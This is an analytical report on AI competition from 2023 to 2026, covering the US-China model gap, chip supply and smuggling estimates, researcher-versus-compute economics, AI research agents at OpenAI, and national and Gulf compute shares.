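The best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the frontier. In July, analysts thought that Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Beijing company Moonshot, could narrow the gap within weeks (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). By late November, Ahmed (2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*) was warning of a gap of up to nine months. The gap seems to rise and fall with each release, without a clear trend.

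Other reports make the two countries sound almost equal. Caixin Global (2026) cites Stanford's estimate that the best American model was 2.7 percent ahead, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, puts the lead at about 3 percent. Percentage differences in test scores are a poor guide to the size of the lead. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152 on Epoch AI's scale and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6, a 5 percent difference that represents about six months of progress at the frontier.

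Measuring the gap in months can also mislead. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months. Their scores were 8 points lower on average, a gap that would have taken seven months to cover at the earlier pace of progress. Progress at the frontier had presumably sped up, so a developer could be fewer months behind without being any closer in ability.

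Chinese developers also seem to get more out of each chip than the American leaders do. Moonshot's K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, used about a sixteenth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5. By the calculation above, a model trained with the same methods and a sixteenth of the compute would be 13 months behind. K2 Thinking was about seven months behind, since American models had passed its score in April. Epoch AI calls its GPT-5 estimate speculative, but that estimate would have to be about four times too high to remove the difference.

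Some of this efficiency may come from American compute. In a process called distillation, a developer asks a rival's model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models. Analysts said this was not the only explanation for the narrowing gap (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). To the extent that the accusation is true, Chinese companies have benefited from chips that American companies paid for, rather than replacing chips with better methods, and would find it hard to overtake the models they learn from.

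### Where China gets its chips

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia. Huawei's best chip is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Measured in computing power, Huawei's output equals 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million.

The main obstacle is memory. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory beside the processor, or the processor sits idle waiting for data. China makes little of this memory, and Huawei has been using up a foreign stockpile. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei's software is also less reliable than Nvidia's, so Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips whenever they can get them.

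Many of those Western chips arrive illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of all the compute in the country and 120 times as many chips as Isambard-AI has. The estimate combines two methods. The first counts chips reported in indictments and the news as diverted from legal channels, then adjusts for undetected cases, which gives about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by their likely sales, which gives about 700,000.

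The true figure could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Trade records suggest that smuggling is substantial. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

A change in American policy could add more to China's computing power than smuggling or Huawei's factories. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that if the United States sold China three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more compute than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029.

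Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is an example of what China can build with its own chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7 percent of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Horinger's computing equipment alone draws about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, about 50 percent more than an H100 and its cooling need together, but China can supply the extra electricity.

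If Huawei's chips ran at a third of their rated speed, Horinger could repeat V3's training in a day and a half and Grok 4's in about seven months. China can therefore train a very large model at a single site with its own chips, but it would struggle to train several at once while also serving hundreds of millions of users.

### What the shortage costs China

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that China can give a few important projects all the compute they need, but that a compute shortage limits how many companies can work at the frontier, how many models they can train at the same time and how widely they can offer them.

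American compute is also divided among many companies. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Google has about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. China as a whole has about 10 percent, so it could match OpenAI by giving all its compute to one project, but it would have to shut down the rest of its AI industry.

Computing power is harder to concentrate for serving customers than for training. DeepSeek designed V3 to store a compressed record of each conversation, which reduces the memory needed per user, but every answer still takes computing time. Heim noted that a company that can serve fewer people also collects less data and earns less to spend on chips. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. This is consistent with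 Heim's account, though lower prices in China may also contribute to the gap.

Chips were not the only constraint on China. In late 2024, weak demand and cautious investors may have held it back as much as the export controls did. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, noted in the same ChinaTalk interview that renting AI chips was reportedly cheaper in China than in the United States, although scarcity would normally raise the price. He also said that most large Chinese technology companies had not increased their investment as the American ones had. According to Brookings, Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

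### Could Canada or France do the same?

By mid-2025 Britain had a public computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, big enough to repeat DeepSeek's V3 training run. It has nearly three times as many chips as DeepSeek used and could have completed the whole run in three weeks. Hundreds of other projects would have had to be suspended. Finding a team with a tested design and years of experiments behind it would have been harder, since Britain's most experienced team works for Google.

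China has several such teams, including those at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and they can learn from one another's published models. China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly ten times as many as all of Canada's AI data centres could hold in 2026. It also has its own chip designers, plenty of electricity and a huge home market. Canada and France have one large advantage, because they can legally buy Nvidia's best chips, but their companies would need far more money and customers to make full use of it.

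Mistral, based in Paris, is one of the few developers outside the United States and China to have tried. Its Medium 3 model, released in May 2025, scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's scale. DeepSeek's updated V3 scored 136.5, and the gap is small enough that the two may have been equally good, so a small European company could come close to DeepSeek's ordinary language model within months. Mistral was further behind the reasoning models. DeepSeek's R1 had scored 139.3 in January, and OpenAI's o3 had reached 147 in April, about ten months ahead of Mistral.

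Mistral has released newer models, but every model that has led Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American. By December 2025 the leading score was above 150, so Mistral would have had to gain more than 15 points in seven months to catch up, about twice as fast as the leading score was rising. Its early use of a mixture of experts did not give France a lasting lead, because DeepSeek was using the same approach, with more parameters and more compute, before the end of that year.

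## How much talent still matters, 2023 to 2026

In mid-2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, CSET asked AI researchers in the United States what their work depended on, and they named people far more often than computing power. The results, published in 2023 as *The Main Resource is the Human* by Micah Musser and colleagues, are direct evidence against the view that computing power had become the limiting input for the whole field.

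### What researchers lacked in 2022

For the survey in *Resource Democratization* (2024), Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues found email addresses for about 31,000 people who either worked at American institutions and had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences, or had AI jobs on LinkedIn. Only 410 completed the survey and another 123 answered part of it, so if the team emailed everyone on its list, fewer than 2 percent replied. Two-thirds of those who finished worked at universities and 29 percent in industry.

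| | People | Compute | Data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very or extremely important to the respondent's most significant project | 90 percent | 52 percent | 51 percent |
| First thing the respondent would buy if the project's budget doubled | 52 percent | About 20 percent | About 20 percent |

The budget question was the closest CSET came to asking respondents for their main constraint, because it concerned which added resource would help them most. Respondents said they rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of people or data than for lack of compute, and 43 percent had not rejected any for lack of compute in the previous two years.

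These answers probably understate the importance of compute, because researchers choose projects that fit their equipment. A professor with eight graphics cards wouldn't consider training a rival to GPT-4 in the first place. One respondent wrote of deliberately choosing work that compute did not block, and thought there was enough of it for several lifetimes. Researchers also have an interest in saying that researchers matter, and CSET itself raised this problem, according to *The AI innovation race* by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

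Respondents who already used the most compute worried most about getting enough, and were more likely to make it their top budget priority. Gelles and colleagues accepted that a shortage of compute was holding back the largest models, but thought this affected only a small minority of researchers. They were probably right on both points. Anthropic, whose researchers belong to that minority, spent more than twice as much on compute as on staff in 2025.

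CSET's May 2023 forecast that growth in the computing needs of the largest models was slowing has held up less well. Two years later, xAI trained Grok 4 with about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4. The respondents had similar expectations to CSET. While 59 percent strongly agreed that compute had driven the past decade's progress, only 40 percent expected it to drive the next decade's, and 53 percent expected better algorithms to do so. Reasoning models and DeepSeek's results suggest they were partly right about algorithms, but the companies that benefited most also kept buying chips.

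### Substitutes and complements

Whether a country with many researchers can make up for a shortage of chips depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. This is the percentage by which a cost-minimizing laboratory increases its compute per researcher when researchers' pay rises by 1 percent relative to the price of compute. Economists call the two inputs substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

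A standard formula, the constant-elasticity production function, shows what follows for output. With equal weight on each input, it is:

output = (½ × chips^r + ½ × researchers^r)^(1/r), where r = (elasticity − 1) ÷ elasticity

If a country has 4 units of chips and 100 units of researchers, its output is (½ × 2 + ½ × 10)², or 36, when the elasticity is 2 (r = ½). When the elasticity is 0.5 (r = −1), its output is 1 ÷ (½ ÷ 4 + ½ ÷ 100), or 7.7.

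| Elasticity | Output | Output with twice the researchers | Output with twice the chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 (substitutes) | 36 | 65 | 41 |
| 1 (the borderline) | 20 | 28 | 28 |
| 0.5 (complements) | 7.7 | 7.8 | 14.8 |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 4 | 4 | 8 |

If the elasticity is 2, this country should train more researchers. If it is 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers could raise output only to 8, while doubling the chips would nearly double output. Countries A and B in the earlier example had an elasticity of 0.

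The same formula gives the incentive to emigrate. In a second country with 100 units of chips and 4 of researchers, one more researcher adds about five times as much as in the first country if the elasticity is 2, and 625 times as much if it is 0.5. So the harder it is to replace chips with people, the more a researcher gains by moving to the country with more chips. Researchers can add almost nothing in the country that trained them even when the country with the chips is very short of them.

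### Two estimates from the leading laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do research could speed up their own improvement without more chips. Over those years compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the laboratories bought far more of it per employee. A 1 percent rise in pay relative to the price of compute went with a 2.6 percent rise in compute per employee, which makes researchers and compute strong substitutes.

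Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of operations. An experiment on a small model may reveal little about a large one, so researchers need to run some on models nearly as large as the best current one, and these become more expensive as models grow. Measured this way, the elasticity was −0.1. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is within the margin of error of 0, which would mean fixed proportions.

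The same purchases can support both answers. Suppose the price of computing halves, researchers' pay doubles, and the largest model needs ten times as much compute as before, so a laboratory gives each researcher ten times as much. If compute is measured in operations, the laboratory bought ten times as much per researcher while the price relative to pay fell by three quarters, which implies an elasticity of about 1.7. If it is measured in full-size experiments, the laboratory bought the same number per researcher as before, even though the price of each relative to pay rose to 2.5 times its earlier level, which implies an elasticity of 0.

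Neither estimate is reliable, partly because the analysis uses only 27 annual observations. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make the lower estimate badly wrong. The higher estimate falls to 1.5, with a wide margin of error, when they use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.9 when they calculate the price of compute differently.

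Other evidence makes it more likely that talent and computing power are complements at the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues found that some methods deliver their full benefit only at large scale. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also describes an episode suggesting that the company had more experiments waiting than chips to run them on. In August, new security rules restricted work on its Astra models, and the chips allocated to them for reinforcement learning fell by 59 percent in a week. Researchers on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed chips. Substitution is probably easier for smaller models, which would also explain why most of CSET's respondents wanted people first.

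### The price of a leading researcher

In 2025 Meta set out to build a "superintelligence" laboratory, reportedly offering leading researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million. Huxiu's *AI人才天价薪酬背后* (2026) recounts the dispute over these offers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that Meta was making them. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed them and called them fairly cheap compared with the value the companies create. A Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received a $100 million bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay. IT168's *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界* (2026) repeats foreign reports of packages worth up to $300 million over four years, but warns that some of the reported figures are inflated.

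Even the disputed sums make commercial sense. A package of $100 million over four years costs $25 million a year. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is about $50 billion, so a researcher who made that compute 0.05 percent more productive would cover the annual cost of the package. A Canadian university might employ someone just as able, but if its cluster cost $5 million a year, the same improvement would save only $2,500.

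High pay is consistent with chips and researchers being either substitutes or complements, because in the formula above more chips make each researcher more productive in both cases. The share of spending that goes to staff is more informative, because as compute per researcher grows, it should rise if the two are complements and fall if they are substitutes. Cottier and colleagues put this share at 29 to 49 percent for models up to 2023, while Anthropic's was at most 30 percent in 2025. This is only weak evidence that chips and researchers are substitutes, because the two figures cover different costs.

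The companies hire researchers partly for knowledge that nobody publishes. 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a report from the Chinese financial press, calls this knowledge the recipe, which covers how large to make the model, how to mix the data, and which approaches have already failed. A single full experiment can cost tens of millions of yuan, so hiring someone who has seen it fail is cheaper than repeating it. One recruiter estimated that 200 people in China can lead a large pre-training run. Zhou Chang left Alibaba for ByteDance in 2024, reportedly for more than 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) a year, and ByteDance's image and video models then improved quickly.

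Only companies with thousands of chips can give people experience managing a frontier training run, so talent depends partly on compute. Britain and Canada can train doctoral students at home, but most of those students can learn to manage such a run only by working for one of a few companies.

Evidence about Chinese talent below the top level conflicts. The same report describes rising pay at every level, with doctoral interns earning 5,000 yuan a day. But by November, Wei Xiaokang, a former head of recruitment at ByteDance and Meituan, was saying that even the top 100 specialists in general-purpose models were in oversupply (Ifeng, 2026). He said that some graduates with papers at leading conferences could not get interviews, and that only people who could open up a new direction were still scarce.

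Both accounts come from recruiters talking about a few employers, and the market may have changed between them. The number of employers seems to be shrinking. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) quotes another recruiter who thinks only about a dozen Chinese companies can still sustain heavy pre-training. If so, good researchers outside those companies become less valuable because they lack chips, like the idle teams in Country A.

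Pay also does little to keep researchers. By one count that Huxiu cites, Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785.

### Where researchers train and work

Researchers were moving between countries less, even as chips became more concentrated. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) repeated its earlier count with authors from the December 2022 NeurIPS conference. It found that 42 percent worked outside their home country, down from 55 percent in 2019. The share who had earned their first degree in China rose from 29 to 47 percent, and more of them were working there. Nearly all the Indian researchers in the 2019 sample had gone abroad, but a fifth of those in the 2022 sample had stayed in India.

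More recent figures come from Stanford HAI, which uses data from the company Zeki on people who publish AI research, models or patents. The data exclude China.

| | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Per 100,000 people | Net flow in 2025 (12-month average) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 220,520 | 65 | +26 |
| India | 50,460 | 3 | −17 |
| Germany | 48,520 | 58 | −2 |
| Britain | 34,370 | 50 | +5 |
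| Canada | 31,450 | 76 | −7 |
| France | 18,820 | 27 | 0 |

The flows appear to be measured in people per month. If so, Britain gained about 60 people over the year, more than any other country in the data except the United States, and Canada lost about 85. Neither number matters much in a pool of more than 30,000, unless the few who moved were exceptional. Canada, which was attracting these people strongly around 2020, still has more of them per head than the United States.

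The American net inflow of researchers fell from 325 a month at its peak in 2022 to 26 in 2025. Stanford HAI reports that the number moving to the United States fell by 80 percent in the last year. The measured fall may shrink as people who moved recently update their profiles or publish from a new address. If the fall is real, the researchers did not go to other countries in the data instead, because the other countries with a net gain gained about 16 people a month combined. Most of those who would otherwise have moved to the United States probably stayed at home, or went to China, which the data cannot show.

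American policy gave rivals a chance to recruit researchers. In January 2025 the Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* (2025) still described human talent as "a core engine" of the AI sector. That September, President Trump imposed a $100,000 charge on new H-1B petitions for skilled workers outside the country. This is a small expense for a company that pays a researcher $25 million a year, but it is more than many universities pay a new PhD. The charge came too late in the year to explain most of the fall in the 2025 data.

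Researchers do not have to live near the chips they use, which may help explain why migration is low despite the 625-fold incentive in the example. Someone in London can run experiments on a cluster in Texas if they work for a company with access to it, as OpenAI's and Google's researchers there do. Researchers can often get access to more computing power by changing employers without moving house. Within the United States, *The Atlantic* counted more than 80 professors who left universities for Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI or Anthropic over the past few years, according to IT168. National migration figures do not capture these job changes, although they affect who benefits from the research.

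### Turning compute into researchers

Until 2025, a company with plenty of chips had to hire people to use them. Now it can also use chips to run agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks such as writing code and running experiments. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people.

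In November OpenAI reported that agents completed without help about 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, four times as much as in mid-August. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day.

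The 46 percent covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and people naturally hand over what they expect an agent to manage. Success also varied widely, from 79 percent for checking on training runs to 25 percent for complex code that serves models to users. Use was uneven too. By OpenAI's count, the top tenth of its researchers each used more than $7,000 of AI a day in mid-August, while the median researcher used a little over $600. Still, a doubling in about seven months is fast, and the tasks are the kind that laboratories used to give to junior staff.

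In the production function, agents that can do research put a country with many researchers and few chips at a disadvantage. Suppose one unit of chips running agents can do the work of one unit of researchers. A country with 100 units of chips and 4 of researchers can then use 48 units of chips for agents. It has 52 units of chips left for experiments and 52 units of research labour, so its output is 52 at any elasticity. A country with 4 units of chips and 100 of researchers gains nothing, because it has no chips to spare from experiments.

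| Elasticity | Output of each country before agents | Chip-rich country with agents | Talent-rich country with agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 36 | 52 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 7.7 | 52 | 7.7 |

The two countries were equal before AI agents. Afterwards, the chip-rich country leads slightly if chips and researchers are substitutes, and by nearly seven to one if they are complements.

A country with plenty of research talent could rent AI agents from abroad. At $2,400 a day for 250 working days, this would cost $600,000 a year per researcher. Renting agents for all of Britain's 34,370 AI authors and inventors would cost about $21 billion a year, more than seven times the government's public compute programme to 2030. Renting them for only the best thousand would cost $600 million a year. British researchers would also pay full price for models that OpenAI's staff use at cost, and they could lose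 access, as customers did in June 2026.

Running agents domestically would take many chips. At $2 an hour per chip, the OpenAI median of $2,400 a day would rent 50 H100s around the clock, so Isambard-AI could support only about 110 researchers at that level. The true number is higher, because the $2,400 is based on list prices, which include OpenAI's profit and other costs. But supporting that many researchers would leave Isambard-AI with no chips for the experiments.

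### The work that agents leave to people

Agents could also make some researchers more valuable for years, and then suddenly less valuable. Suppose a project takes 100 hours of human work and agents take over 80 of them. The researcher can finish five projects in the time that one used to take, so each remaining hour is worth up to five times as much. If agents take over 95 hours, it is worth up to 20 times as much. If they take over all 100, human work is worth no more than the compute that could replace it.

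*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks that cannot fully substitute for one another. In this model, better AI gets more work from each chip and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. As long as that share stays well above zero, adding AI agents without adding people brings diminishing returns. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* makes the same point. OpenAI expects the hardest tasks to automate to become the main bottleneck, and compute to matter more as other obstacles disappear.

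The work left to people so far seems to be deciding what to try and judging whether it worked. High-level planning accounts for very little of what OpenAI's agents write, and in the six months to July people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Technical support is already losing value. Several OpenAI teams saw fewer colleagues ask them for help with experiments, and one stopped holding its help sessions.

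Canada and Britain have researchers with good judgement, including some of the field's founders. But researchers who use AI agents to finish five projects instead of one also need to run five times as many experiments, so agents mainly benefit those whose employers have the chips. Agents may therefore raise the pay of leading Canadian researchers while reducing what Canada gains from having trained them.

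The effect on doctoral programmes, which both countries put at the centre of their first AI strategies, is harder to predict. Students have traditionally learned judgement by doing the smaller tasks that AI agents are taking over, so a government that cut places now could run short of experienced researchers later. But OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and a student who began a four-year doctorate in autumn 2026 will not finish until 2030.

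## Which countries rose and which fell, 2019 to 2026

By Element AI's count, Britain had about a fifth as many AI specialists on LinkedIn as the United States in 2018, and Canada had about an eighth. Britain now has at most a twenty-fourth as much AI compute as the United States, and Canada has roughly a seventieth.

The table lists Element AI's count alongside recent estimates of compute and Stanford HAI's count of notable models. Several compute cells are blank because the available national totals include planned data centres as well as working ones.

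| | Position and share in the 2018 LinkedIn count | Latest estimate of AI compute | Notable models, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | First, 41 percent | 72 percent of compute added since 2022 | 50 |
| China | Ninth, 2 percent | About 10 percent of compute added since 2022 | 30 |
| Britain | Second, 8 percent | Between 0.5 and 3 percent, 2024–25 | 1 |
| Canada | Third, 5 percent | About 300 MW, or 1 percent, 2026 | 1 |
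| France | | | 1 |
| Germany | | | |
| Japan | | | |
| South Korea | | | 5 |
| India | Tenth, 2 percent | | |
| United Arab Emirates | | | |
| Saudi Arabia | | | |

China ranked ninth in the LinkedIn data mostly because LinkedIn covers the country poorly. It ranked second in authors at AI conferences that year, a more reliable count, so the top two countries have not changed. The gaps between countries have changed more than their order. In 2018 the United States had about four times as many conference authors as China, and since 2022 it has gained about seven times as much compute as China. China has far more compute than Britain or Canada, but it is further behind the United States in compute than it was in conference authors.

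### Two counts of the world's chips

Epoch AI estimated each country's share of AI compute by searching public reports for clusters, which are groups of AI chips that work as one computer, and adding up the performance of those it found. By this estimate, the United States had about three-quarters of that total in May 2025 and China had 15 percent. Germany, Japan and France, long among the leading hosts of scientific supercomputers, had only marginal shares.

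These data include only clusters that someone has written about, and they cover perhaps 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. The Federal Reserve (2026) warned that the Chinese figures are lower bounds because so little information about China's computers is public.

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so Epoch AI could trace much of their movement through customs records. It also counted the chips China makes for itself.

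The method more likely to miss Chinese clusters nonetheless gives China the larger share. One likely reason is that it also misses a lot of American capacity. The cluster figures also end earlier, in May 2025, and American buying has sped up since then. 何 reported that the United States took 78 percent of new AI compute in the first half of 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that rate had held since 2022, more than a third of all the compute in the estimate would have arrived in the first half of 2026, and the American share before 2026 would have been about 68 or 69 percent.

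Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, uses Epoch AI's data on chip ownership and gives a lower figure for China. It puts China's share at about 5 percent in H100-equivalents but about 11 percent in gigawatts, because Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work. The customs estimate is 10 percent, and smuggling may explain part of the difference, since smuggled chips could easily be missing from ownership records. China's true share could be anywhere from 5 to 15 percent, a range probably wider than any third country's entire share.

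### What is left for everyone else

In the customs estimate, about 190 countries other than the United States and China share the remaining 18 percent. Europe 2031 estimates that Europe has roughly 5 percent of the world's AI compute, down from 6 or 7 percent in early 2025. That would leave about 13 percent for Canada, Japan, South Korea, India, the Gulf, South-East Asia and the rest of the world, though this figure is rough because Europe 2031 measures compute in gigawatts.

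American companies own much of this remainder, since the hyperscalers also build abroad. Other countries' own companies and governments must therefore control well below 18 percent.

The Tony Blair Institute's estimate of 3 percent for Britain looks too high, because it would be more than half of Europe's total, and Europe 2031 finds that most European AI compute is in the Nordic countries. The lower figure in the table is based on a site-by-site inventory in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026), which draws on public records of 9,946 data centres. The paper classes a site as an AI data centre if there is direct evidence of AI chips or AI work, or if features such as its power capacity and liquid cooling resemble those of known AI sites. It projects that AI data centres in Britain will use 8.1 TWh of electricity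 in 2030, 28 times as much as in 2024. That implies they used about 0.3 TWh in 2024, or 0.5 percent of the world total. This is probably too low, because the inventory leaves out sites whose purpose is unclear.

Canada's 1 percent share is the consultancy BCG's estimate of 300 MW divided by the roughly 30 GW that Europe 2031 gives for the world at the start of 2026. Canada's figure includes capacity that foreign companies use.

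### The Gulf states get permission to build

Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia was a leading centre of AI research in 2019, but both had the energy and capital that American AI companies were seeking abroad by 2025. That May, during a visit by President Trump, the UAE announced a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described it as the largest such project outside the United States. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, is leading construction. The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1 GW cluster built with OpenAI, Oracle and other American companies.

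The UAE could pay for the chips but needed American permission to import them. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Lennart Heim recalled that the US had extended its chip controls to the UAE and Saudi Arabia in 2023. The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited the UAE to about 50,000 H100s, not counting chips for approved companies, but the Trump administration withdrew the rule in the same month the UAE announced the campus. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the full campus would hold the equivalent of 20 million H100s, 400 times that limit.

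The permission came with conditions. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States. Some of the money that made the UAE attractive is therefore adding to American compute.

American chip approvals have been much smaller than the Gulf companies' plans. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA AI cloud* mentions American approval of up to 70,000 advanced chips for G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state AI company. At about 2 kilowatts each, those chips would draw 140 MW, less than the first 200 MW phase of Stargate UAE. Humain and Nvidia plan for up to 600,000 chips over three years, some of them in the United States.

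In late October 2026, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reported that the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi should start operating by the end of the year. In mid-November, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026) still described it as due. If the site opens on time, it will be about as large as OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was in December 2025. It could run about 100,000 GB200s, equivalent to 250,000 H100s, or about 1 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

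The rest of the campus will be harder to power. Zanon (2026) reports in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the campus, at full capacity, could use electricity equal to a quarter of the country's current demand.

### Missiles and data centres

The war with Iran began in February 2026, and Iran responded to American and Israeli air strikes by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March its attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April the Iranian armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed.

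By September, according to people who spoke to Reuters, the UAE was redesigning the project. The first phase would go ahead with added protection, but the rest would probably become a network of sites across the country instead of a single campus. Officials were considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete, and putting some facilities underground or inside mountains. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned, and Reuters could not establish how the changes would affect the cost or schedule.

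A dispersed network would suit inference, because each request needs only a few chips, but it would be less well suited to the largest training runs. The UAE could therefore build all 5 GW and still lose some of the value of a single site.

Using the Carnegie model, Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that if the war slowed Emirati projects by a year and a half, the UAE would fall from first to fourth among their ten countries. The model accounts only for the delay, but a data centre within range of Iranian missiles could also be hit. If an attack has a 2 percent chance each year of destroying the servers at a 1 GW site, which cost about $24 billion, the expected loss is $480 million a year. That is more than the site's entire electricity bill at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, so even a small risk of attack can cancel the benefit of cheap energy, which was one of the Gulf's main attractions.

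The war also threatens Gulf investment in AI. Epoch AI judged in an April summary that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, the route for much of the Gulf's oil, could disrupt that investment but probably would not derail the world's AI buildout.

### Humain's plans and Humain's chips

Saudi Arabia has achieved less so far. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that Humain wants 3 GW of AI data-centre capacity by 2030. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund owns 51 percent of Humain, and the oil company Saudi Aramco owns the rest. At American prices, 3 GW would cost about $114 billion. The Aramco deal provides 9.9 billion riyals (about $2.6 billion) for future investment, and a state infrastructure fund agreed in November to lend up to $667 million.

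Humain's first sites have been delayed or have grown more slowly than it hoped. *How Humain plans to use US chips* (Capacity, August 2025) reported that data centres in Riyadh and Dammam would open in the second quarter of 2026 with up to 100 MW at first. *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (MEED, September 2026) reported that building had begun on the first 100 MW of a 1.5 GW campus on the Red Sea. A month later, *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (MEED, 2026) reported that Humain was inviting construction bids for a 100 MW site in Riyadh. Humain does run a cluster of recent Nvidia chips that handles work for the Ministry of Commerce, but Middle East AI News calls the cluster a small fraction of what the company has committed to build.

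The November loans would fund power infrastructure for far more chips than they would buy. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) breaks them down into up to $293 million for chips drawing about 25 MW and up to $373 million for substations and power lines that could serve 1 GW. At Epoch AI's prices, servers and networking for 25 MW cost about $600 million, so the chip financing would cover about half of that cost.

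Saudi Arabia is paying for a grid connection 40 times as large as its chip order. Nexithon Technologies sees this as a bet that power connections will become scarcer than chips. A simpler explanation is that power lines take years to build and have to come first, whereas Humain can buy chips only as Washington approves them.

### How the Emirates came second in the world

*The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a ranking by TRG Datacenters, put the UAE second in the world with 23.1 million H100-equivalents. Saudi Arabia was third and South Korea fourth. China was seventh, with a third as much compute as India.

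The company used Epoch AI's cluster database, which clearly labels sites as planned or working, but the ranking adds the two together.

| | Total in the ranking (H100-equivalents) | Part that Epoch AI lists as planned | Planned completion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Arab Emirates | 23.1 million | 22.5 million | 2029–2030 |
| Saudi Arabia | 7.2 million | 7.1 million | 2028–2031 |
| South Korea | 5.1 million | 5.1 million | 2028 |
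| France | 2.4 million | 2.4 million | 2028 |
| India | 1.2 million | 1.1 million | 2027 |

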